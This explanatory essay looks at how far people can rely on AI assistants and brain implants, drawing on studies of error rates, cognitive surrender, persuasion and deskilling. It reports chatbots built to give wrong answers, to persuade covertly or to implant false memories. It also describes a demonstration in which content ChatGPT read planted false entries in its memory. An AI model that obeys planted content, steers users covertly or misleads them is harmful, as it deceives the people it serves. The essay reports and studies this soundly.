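Small error rates add up. If Maria asks 20 questions a day and the assistant is right 97 per cent of the time, she will get at least one wrong answer on 46 per cent of days, assuming the errors are independent.

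About 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers came from misreading a picture. People did best on the pictures but often made mistakes in logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. So if the assistant misreads a scanned quote, Maria could catch the error by looking at the scan. She would have to look closely, because in 40 per cent of the failures Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

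Factual questions bring a different problem, because a model that doesn't know the answer may guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of questions that originally covered 42 topics, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or an admission that it didn't know. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in November 2026. A month earlier the firm had put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50 per cent. The lowest rates on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page are 4 per cent, for two of Google's Gemini 4 models.

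A model can have a high rate and still answer most questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the same test with 79 per cent of answers correct and a net score of 67, which is roughly the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It therefore answers about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly and leaves about 9 per cent unanswered or partly answered, so it gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. A low rate is no sign of wide knowledge, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8 per cent.

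Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools, using questions that people type into Google. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9 per cent of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. About 5.9 per cent could have made someone miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. The rate was one answer in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. According to *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test went through its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable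 results on the web.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes a case in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. A voter who asks because she doesn't know the deadline can't tell from the answer alone that it is wrong. Searching the web isn't perfect either. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time, and one expert said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students using an ordinary search engine did as well.

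### Whether users catch the errors

Shaw and Nave (2026, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*) tested how common cognitive surrender is by giving participants seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

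In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, always with a short explanation. People consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they accepted 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. People working alone got 46 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71 per cent right when it was accurate and 32 per cent when it wasn't.

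These people could have checked every answer with a little arithmetic, so the puzzles are close to a best case for catching errors. But more than half of the answers people gave unaided were wrong, so many of those who accepted the chatbot's error might have made it themselves. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, far more often than a current model would be on such puzzles. People might trust a chatbot less if it failed that often in daily use, or they might be less alert to errors that come once a month, and the experiments can't show which.

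In a second experiment, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Those in a hurry accepted 67 per cent of the right answers they got from the chatbot and 72 per cent of the wrong ones, so whether they accepted an answer did not indicate whether it was right. But hurried people who used an accurate chatbot still did much better than those who worked alone. Across all three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its wrong answers.

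The chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, their average confidence was 77 per cent, against 65 per cent for those working alone, and it did not drop reliably as the chatbot gave them more wrong answers. This fits the earlier finding that people who search online overestimate what they know. In 2025, Daniela Fernandes and colleagues at Aalto University had 246 people use ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. The participants scored about three points higher than people who had taken the test without AI, but they overestimated their scores by about four points. Those who knew most about AI judged their scores least accurately.

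People rely on how confident they feel to decide when to look again. If Maria's confidence rises whenever the assistant answers, whether rightly or wrongly, she loses the doubt that would have sent her back to the quotes.

### When checking helps

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's answers when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Four probabilities describe how close Maria comes to it:

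- p is the chance that the assistant is right.
- f is the chance that she rejects a right answer.
- d is the chance that she rejects a wrong answer.
- q is the chance that she gets the answer right by other means after rejecting the assistant's.

She ends up with the right answer if she accepts a right one, if she rejects a right one but then recovers it, or if she catches a wrong one and corrects it. Adding these up gives:

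accuracy = p(1 − f) + pfq + (1 − p)dq

Suppose the system is right 95% of the time (p = 0.95), and Maria rejects 5% of its right answers (f = 0.05) and 20% of its wrong ones (d = 0.2). When she rejects an answer, she works out the correct one herself 60% of the time (q = 0.6). Out of 10,000 answers, 9,500 are right. Maria rejects 475 of those and replaces 190 of them with wrong answers. She also rejects 100 of the 500 wrong answers and corrects 60. Her accuracy is 0.937, so she would have done better by accepting every answer, which would have given 0.95.

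Checking helps when the rescued answers outnumber the spoiled ones, which happens when

d/f > p/(1 − p) × (1 − q)/q

The left side is how many times more likely she is to reject a wrong answer than a right one. In the example this ratio is 4, but it would have to be more than 12.7. The table gives the ratio she needs for assistants of different quality.

| The assistant is right | Ratio needed if q = 0.6 | Ratio needed if q = 0.9 |
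|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| 95% of the time | 12.7 | 2.1 |
| 99% of the time | 66 | 11 |

A person who is right more often than the assistant would gain even by rejecting its answers at random and using her own. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot were 2.8 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. For someone who is right 60 per cent of the time on her own, rejecting answers in that ratio improves on the assistant's accuracy only if the assistant is right less than about 81 per cent of the time. As assistants get better, casually checking their answers becomes worse than accepting them all.

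This conclusion depends heavily on q. If Maria can look the answer up somewhere reliable, q is close to 1 and she loses only time by rejecting a right answer. A voter, for example, can safely check every deadline on the election office's website. Checking is weak when she reads the answer, feels uneasy and substitutes her own guess. When she can't look the answer up, q depends on how well she can do the task herself, so her checking will become less useful if her unaided ability declines.

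The formula also counts all wrong answers as equally bad. If the assistant's rare errors are dangerous and Maria's own are only inconvenient, checking can be worth it even when it lowers her score. Because p varies by question, she can accept the assistant's arithmetic and focus on checking things it tends to get wrong, such as figures read from a photograph.

### Designs that help people catch errors

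A warning that AI makes mistakes might make people reject more wrong answers, but it could also make them reject more right ones. Useful designs help people reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, incentives and immediate feedback helped participants tell when a chatbot was wrong. Half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent among the others, and 8 per cent of its right answers, compared with 12 per cent. Even so, they got only 46 per cent of the puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong, while people with the same incentives got 64 per cent right when working alone. Instant feedback is also rare outside a laboratory. A homeowner who hires a bad roofer on an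 assistant's recommendation may not find out for years.

Explanations help people catch wrong answers less than one might hope. In these experiments, people accepted most of the chatbot's wrong answers even though each came with an explanation. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos at Harvard compared explanations with designs that make people think first, for instance by asking them to decide before they see the AI's decision. These designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them less, so companies have little reason to build them.

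An assistant could also signal its own doubt. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39 per cent of the failures they examined, compared with 14 per cent for Google's and 7 per cent for OpenAI's. They did not measure how often the models hedge when they are right, so it is unclear whether the hedges would help. A model that hedges equally often on right and wrong answers would raise f along with d. Admitting ignorance is a clearer signal, and the low guessing rates of some Gemini models show that developers can get models to do it.

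Asking a model the same question again catches some of its errors. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and about half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. Repeating a question would reveal only the second kind of error. Rewording it may catch more, since in most of the groups where a leading model made a mistake, it missed only one of the four variants. Asking a different company's model is a weaker check than it seems, because models tend to fail on the same questions. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant while mostly getting the other three right.

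All of these designs depend on the user being able to tell when an answer has come from outside. If a brain link made answers feel like her own thoughts, she would lose that ability, d and f would both fall towards zero, and her accuracy would equal p. In the worked example, that would raise her accuracy from 0.937 to 0.95, so automatic trust, which an extended mind is supposed to require, is not always careless. But this holds only if the errors are accidents, because someone who can choose the errors can put them where they do the most damage.

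### Steering

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI can change people's minds. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. They shifted ratings 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

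In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased donations by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased them by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. The people being persuaded could hardly tell true claims from false ones. Their sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how much of what they had heard was false (a correlation of 0.05), which suggests they were about as likely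 to reject a true claim as a false one.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found a much smaller effect when the persuasion was hidden in ordinary use. They built their own chatbot, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and then divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single openly persuasive conversation.

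The eight weeks of covert argument moved people by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In votes on a proposal for $1,500 a month, those shifts are equivalent to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Both papers show that a sustained argument works, since the open conversation was the same kind of test that Hackenburg's team ran. Velez and colleagues add that such arguments seldom happen on their own. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was meant to influence never saw the message, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. When basic income did come up, the chatbot typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who saw the argument more often were no more persuaded. Some people also noticed,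 and the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again months after the conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations had disappeared.

The evidence that a chatbot could manipulate people's politics on a mass scale by slipping in remarks is weak, at least for now. The researchers instructed the covert chatbot to be restrained and did not train the model to persuade, but a determined company could drop those limits. On the other hand, they expected basic income to be an easy subject and would expect smaller effects on a more divisive one.

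Neither experiment covers what Maria does most. When she asks which roofer to hire, she raises the subject herself, expects several hundred words of reasons, and has no settled opinion to defend. A biased chatbot would not have to wait for a chance to bring up the subject, as the covert chatbot did. It could favour one roofer using only true sentences, by mentioning his guarantee and leaving out the scaffolding, and she would have to read the quotes to notice. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could find such a bias by asking a chatbot the same questions over time and comparing the answers, which would work better than relying on each user to spot it.

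### Tampering

Tampering can affect either what the user remembers or what her device stores. Human memory is easy to alter with leading questions, as the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus has shown since the 1970s. In 2024 Loftus, Samantha Chan, Pat Pataranutaporn and others tested whether a chatbot makes this worse. They showed 200 people a video of a crime and then asked some of them questions about it, five of which were misleading. One group answered a written survey, and another talked to a chatbot that confirmed and elaborated on mistaken answers. The chatbot group formed more than three times as many false memories as people who weren't questioned, and 1.7 times as many as the survey group. The false memories were still there a week later.

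The researchers designed that chatbot to mislead, so the experiment shows what such a system can do but doesn't measure how often ordinary assistants mislead people. An assistant that tends to agree with its user might still have a similar effect by accident. If Maria wrongly recalls that the tenant promised to pay for a broken window, and the assistant drafts a letter that repeats the promise in detail, she may later remember those details too.

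Outsiders can sometimes alter the notes an assistant keeps about its user. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that material ChatGPT read on a user's behalf could plant false entries in its long-term memory. In his demonstration, ChatGPT recorded that its user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. Unlike an error in a single answer, a planted entry can affect every later conversation until somebody deletes it. A false note that Maria has already vetted a certain roofer would bias every comparison she asks for in the same way, so asking again wouldn't expose it.

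This is like a stranger writing in Otto's notebook. Clark and Chalmers's condition that the user must have consciously endorsed the information in the past now looks like good security practice. An assistant could show its user each new entry and store it only if she agrees. She could also read through the stored entries now and then, which is easier than checking her own memory.

With implants, the consequences can be physical. In 2016 Laurie Pycroft and colleagues at Oxford used the word "brainjacking" for unauthorised control of a brain implant. They warned that an attacker who changed the settings of a deep brain stimulator might impair a patient's movement, cause pain or alter mood and impulse control, though they knew of no such attack on a patient. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers because a flaw could have let someone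 nearby reprogram them. The agency had no reports of anyone being harmed.

Wireless updates allow such repairs without surgery, but they also give attackers a way into the device, so makers have to protect them well for as long as the patient has it.

Implants that only read from the brain are less exposed to this danger. If someone interfered with Casey Harrell's speech decoder, he could see the wrong words on his screen and object. The user of an implant that writes into the brain has no screen to check. In the 2024 memory experiment, some stimulation patterns made patients' recall worse, which the researchers found by testing it. A patient at home whose memory had got slightly worse would need someone else to examine the device to find out whether the cause was the disease, a bad night's sleep or a changed setting.

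## What people can still do without the device

When Maria can't look an answer up, she can check the assistant only as well as her own skill allows, and critics of dependence expect that skill to fade. Researchers have tested this in three ways, which news reports often confuse. Some test people while they have the tool, which measures aided ability, A[E]. Others take the tool away and test people within minutes, and a few wait weeks or years before testing people without it. Both of these measure unaided ability, A[∅], but only the delayed tests can show a lasting change.

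Most experiments with AI last about an hour and give people something new to learn, so a low score afterwards is a sign of missed practice, not of a lost skill. Missed practice does harm, but mainly to beginners, and it is poor evidence that an experienced manager will forget how to do her job.

How well people do with a tool is a poor guide to how well they will do without it. In *The education of an AI skeptic*, David Deming (2026) describes a Brown University course that supposedly banned AI. Students averaged 96 per cent on a take-home midterm. The professor then announced a supervised final exam, many students dropped the course, and the average fell to 49 per cent. The two exams were different, so the gap doesn't measure how much AI had helped, but nobody could have predicted the final average from the midterm average. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*,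 points out that records of AI use also leave out unaided skill, because they show people's tasks and the results but not whether the users are getting better at the work themselves. Fan doesn't claim that AI has eroded skills across the population, only that existing measurements can't settle whether it has.

### Minutes after the device is gone

The modern research began with memory, in four experiments that Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published in 2011 on what became known as the Google effect. In one, 32 students typed trivia statements into a computer, which told them the folder where it had saved each one. Afterwards they recalled 23 per cent of the statements but 49 per cent of the folders. The team concluded that people who expect to find information again remember its location better than its content. But the folders were easier to recall, because the students were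 reminded of each statement and had only six folder names to choose from, while they had to recall the statements without a prompt. In another experiment, people who thought the computer would erase what they typed remembered more of it than people who thought the computer would save it.

The experiment on thinking of computers has held up worst. After hard trivia questions, people took longer to name the colour in which a word like "Google" appeared, which the team took as a sign that they were already thinking of searching. In 2018, a project that repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* could not reproduce this result, and *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* reports another unsuccessful attempt. The result about saved files has held up better. In 2021, Julia Schooler and Benjamin Storm found that people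 remembered saved information less well than deleted information only if they had reason to trust the saving. Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, pooled the later studies and found that the effect was stronger on phones than on computers, and weaker in people who already knew more.

Even where the Google effect is real, it is a weak reason for alarm. People who don't memorise a fact they can look up save themselves some work, and none of these experiments tested whether they became worse at memorising when they tried to.

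Skills suffer more than stored facts do. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand Turkish high school students over four maths sessions. One group practised with notes and textbooks, another with a chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with a tutor version that used teachers' guidance and gave hints without giving away the answer. The chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the tutor raised them by 127 per cent. In an exam with no help, students who had practised with the chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had AI, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as the group without AI. The chatbot got these problems wrong about half the time, so bad answers may explain part of the harm, and a current model might do less of that damage.

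Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 American adults online for the largest recent trials, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In two experiments, participants worked through a series of fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given GPT-5 the solutions, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The third experiment did the same with reading comprehension. The table gives the results for those last three problems.

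| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the top row is too large. The team excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but someone who can't do fractions could still solve those by asking the AI. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which left more people who were weak at fractions in the AI group. The second experiment instead excluded people based on a test taken before the practice began, and the gap fell to 6 points. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically reliable.

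Some of the 6-point gap after a quarter of an hour comes from practice, because the people without AI had just done 11 problems by themselves. Motivation probably matters too, because nobody earned anything for a right answer, and someone who has just lost a helpful machine has little reason to struggle on. Liu and colleagues treat giving up as a result in its own right. They suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so unaided work feels harder and they turn to the AI sooner next time. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a similar cycle that Choudhuri and colleagues proposed after surveying 299 students in science and engineering. If such a cycle runs for years, its effects could be large. But Liu's team tested people immediately, and they say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours, let alone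 build up.

Programmers show the same pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 people who regularly wrote Python code to complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the whole solution. On a quiz immediately afterwards, without AI, the assisted group scored 17 per cent lower, and it had not finished the tasks reliably faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to supervise AI-written code. The group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. Tamkin works for Anthropic, which sells AI coding assistants, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there, so neither had a commercial reason to want this result.

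The study is small and covers one library, one afternoon and a chat assistant that would now count as old. Modern coding agents do far more of the work, and Shen and Tamkin expect the loss of learning to be greater with them. In their first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people who had agreed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, which carried an explicit warning, a quarter still did. Researchers who run such trials online without watching participants' screens may be comparing AI users with other AI users, which would hide a real effect.

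### The dispute over "Your Brain on ChatGPT"

In a small but well-known 2025 study, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab divided 54 people into three groups, who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Each person wrote three essays in separate sessions while wearing a cap of electrodes that recorded the brain's electrical activity. Activity in different parts of the brain was least coordinated in the ChatGPT users, who also felt least that the essays were their own. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

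In a fourth session, 18 people returned and swapped conditions. Those who had been using ChatGPT now wrote unaided, and their brains still seemed less engaged. Kosmyna's team called this "cognitive debt", meaning that people avoid mental effort while the AI does the work but face the consequences later.

The first three sessions measured people only while they had the tool. Someone who writes less of an essay will remember less of it, and her brain will have less to coordinate. The same would be true if she had hired a ghostwriter, so these results don't show that ChatGPT damages the brain. Much of the press coverage treated them as evidence that it does, although the researchers had asked journalists to avoid phrases like "brain rot".

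The evidence for cognitive debt comes from the fourth session, in which only nine people switched from ChatGPT to writing alone. They were writing without help for the first time in the study, while the people who had worked unaided from the start had already practised three times, so some difference would be likely even if ChatGPT had no lasting effect. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, welcomed the work but argued that some of its results should be read more conservatively, citing the sample size, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reporting. The finding about quotations is easy to believe and doesn't depend on the brain recordings, but showing that a few essays with ChatGPT leave a lasting deficit would require many more people in the fourth session.

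### Weeks and months later

A larger experiment with a similar task had the opposite result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technical subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half of them could use AI alongside the usual sources. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, those allowed to use AI scored 6.7 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, and their new unaided essays were better written and more relevant to the question.

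The task probably explains part of the difference. Kosmyna's participants wrote on general themes, where there was little to learn, and the ChatGPT group had no other source. Contractor and Reyes's students had to learn new facts, and the AI could explain them. The students with AI spent 12 per cent less time writing and 10 per cent more time reading and searching. This is some of the best evidence so far that people use the effort they save on other thinking, although these students knew that a test was coming and that their pay depended on it. Each test had only five questions, some students broke the rules on the first test, and the gains tended to be larger for students with better grades.

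Other delayed tests have had less encouraging results. In Brazil, André Barcaui had 120 undergraduates prepare a presentation with or without ChatGPT and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group scored 57.5 per cent and the others 68.5, though about a third of the students never took the test. In a much smaller American experiment, 22 programmers worked with either an AI coding assistant or a human partner, then repeated the tasks alone about a week later. Performance dropped more among those who had worked with the AI.

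The most extensive evidence comes from an online maths platform with ten years of records covering 3.2 million interactions. Sina Rismanchian and colleagues compared problems that students can paste into a chatbot with problems built around graphs, which were harder to paste. According to Stanford's repository of research on AI in education, the time high school students spent learning from the pasteable problems fell by 31.3 per cent after ChatGPT came out, and college students' time fell by 26.9 per cent. Ten- and eleven-year-olds' time didn't change. On supervised tests given later, the odds of a correct answer on the pasteable problems fell by 25 per cent. A student who would once have got 75 per cent right would now get about 69 per cent. Scores on unsupervised tests went up.

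The researchers couldn't see who used AI, so they inferred it from the kind of problem. But few other explanations fit a fall in study time, lower supervised scores and higher unsupervised ones, all on exactly the problems that are easy to hand over to AI. Because these were ordinary students doing homework, the result is probably a better guide to daily life than an experiment in which a researcher gives someone an assistant and asks her to learn.

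### Doctors and drivers

None of these people had a skill and then lost it. Studying that kind of loss requires people who were already good at something, and few studies have done this.

In a 2020 study, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers in a virtual environment where they had to find their own way. Those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory. The researchers retested 13 of them three years after the first test, and those who had used GPS most in between had declined the most. The heavy users hadn't rated their sense of direction as worse, which is evidence against the possibility that people with a poor sense of direction use GPS more. But 13 is a very small sample, and the researchers didn't randomly assign GPS use.

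Colonoscopy provides a better test because hospitals count the results. Doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, compares how 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without such software before and after it was introduced. In the three months before, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without it. If the fall is real, about six in every hundred patients left with a growth that the same doctors would have found earlier.

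The doctors weren't randomly assigned, and three months is short enough that the season, a change in the kind of patient or some other trend could have affected the result. A Norwegian trial has since tested for the same effect and not found it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients with at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

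| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the software. After they lost it, their performance, adjusted for differences between the patients, returned to its starting level. The experienced doctors hardly changed at any stage. So the software was a pure extender for the less experienced doctors, and it did not measurably train or harm anyone.

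But the Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with anything from a small improvement to a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly the size of the Polish drop. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced Norwegians also got no benefit from the software while they had it, so perhaps they paid it little attention, in which case losing it would not have affected them. A third study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), reports that doctors who had trained with such software later did better colonoscopies, but it compared only six doctors.

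Maria, who has compared quotes for years, might lose some of that skill within months of relying on the device, but nobody has yet measured this kind of loss well.

### Older adults

In the first generation to grow old with computers, people who use digital technology have had less cognitive impairment than those who don't, the opposite of what we would expect if devices wore the mind down over decades. *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) combined 57 studies of 411,430 adults over 50. People who used computers, phones or the internet had 0.42 times the odds of cognitive impairment that non-users had. If 20 in every 100 non-users were impaired, about 10 in every 100 users would be. In the studies that followed people over time, users declined at about three-quarters of the rate of non-users. The link remained after the researchers allowed for education,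 income and health, and none of the studies linked technology with a higher risk of dementia.

This is good evidence against the claim that ordinary screen use causes "digital dementia", but much weaker evidence that technology protects anyone, because people whose minds are starting to fail may stop using computers long before a doctor notices. Researchers can adjust for schooling, but not easily for this early decline. Benge and Scullin say that the direction of cause still needs testing.

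A newer analysis, *Associations of internet use and specific patterns with cognitive function* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), gives more reason for doubt. It pooled 25 studies and also found that older internet users did better on cognitive tests, but the link was about as strong for entertainment as for practical uses. If the internet helped by exercising the mind, searching for information and managing money would probably help more than watching videos. Sharper people may simply do more of everything online, though it could also be that any regular activity helps. Results varied enormously between studies, so the average isn't very informative.

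Most of the studies in *Does Use of Digital Technologies Help or Harm Cognition among Older Adults?* (Benge and Scullin, 2026) relied on cognitive tests, which people usually take without their phones, so the scores reflect unaided ability. About a quarter instead used a diagnosis of dementia or mild impairment. Doctors diagnose dementia partly by whether someone can still manage daily life, and a person whose phone reminds her to take her pills and pay her bills manages better. She may be diagnosed later than her neighbour even though her memory is no better. That would be a real benefit, but it would be a gain in A[E], not A[∅].

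The studies date from 2011 to 2024, so the devices were mostly computers and phones used to store and find information. Learning to use them was hard work for people who had grown up without them. Using a chatbot to draft a letter takes much less effort, and such chatbots are too new for anyone to have grown old using them.

### Adding up the classroom trials

Researchers have run far more trials on students than on anyone else, so the strongest evidence comes from reviews of those trials. The reviews differ on how encouraging the results are.

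Deming read 75 studies, mostly randomised trials, and counted 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative, which was better than he had expected. To check whether researchers were hiding bad results, he looked at the 14 studies whose plans had certainly been published in advance, and found almost the same proportion of positives. One of the trials that impressed him took place in Sierra Leone, where teachers used Google's Guided Learning tool in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Pupils worked in pairs towards goals that the teacher had set, and they learned much more maths than pupils who had ordinary lessons. Google helped to run this trial of its own product. The pupils also had a teacher in the room, so their situation was very different from that of a student using a chatbot alone.

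AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford review published in November, was stricter about evidence. Only 52 of the 1,686 papers in its collection tested cause and effect to the reviewers' standard. Walker, Fesler and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand something than when they use it to produce work, and that neither use helps consistently. Students often found learning with AI more enjoyable but did not learn more. Some gains lasted for up to a week, but no study yet shows whether they last longer. Most of the newest trials took place in colleges, so they provide little evidence about children.

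Summaries of this research give too optimistic a picture. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports that every published meta-analysis of AI in education found substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at a community college in Indiana, audited 14 of them and found serious flaws in each, including references that don't exist and statistics that can't be right. One included an experiment in which nursing students who studied with an instructor and AI for three hours a week did better than students who had no study sessions. O'Neill also found that two-thirds of journals' calls for papers on the subject specifically invited work on the benefits. The results so far from his own analysis, which uses sounder methods, are much less favourable.

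Deming's count is more careful than those meta-analyses, but it gives a trial with 22 people the same weight as one with 770. It also mixes studies that took the AI away before the test with studies of other questions, such as which of two AI tutors works better.

### Which habits preserve ability

Nearly all of these researchers suspect that how people use AI matters more than whether they use it. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of their programmers and sorted those who had AI into six patterns of use.

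| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions until she understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed her own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
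| Had the AI find and fix the errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The programmers who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored 26 points higher. Those who kept asking the AI to fix things were the slowest and scored the lowest. Asking for code doesn't have to prevent learning if the programmer then makes sure she understands it. But each group had only two to seven people, and they chose how to use the AI themselves, so those who asked about concepts may have been people who would have learned well anyway.

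The same objection applies to other evidence of this kind, though it is a little weaker for Liu's second experiment. People who mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who had never had AI, and those who ignored the AI solved 89 per cent. The groups had scored about equally on the easy test at the start, so the difference isn't just due to skill at fractions, but keener people may still have asked for hints. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who used AI to explain things kept their gains a week later, while those who had it draft the essay lost the improvement in quality as soon as they wrote alone.

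To rule out the possibility that keener people simply use AI differently, researchers have to assign how people use it. Experiments that do this have had mixed results. Bastani's tutor, which withheld answers, avoided the harm the ordinary chatbot caused. But when Cao and colleagues gave 199 American college students either an immediate answer with an explanation or a series of hints first, those who got the immediate answer did better on the test. Walker and colleagues suggest that the content of the help matters more than whether it comes as a hint. Bastani's tutor used guidance from teachers, while the AI wrote the hints in Cao's study.

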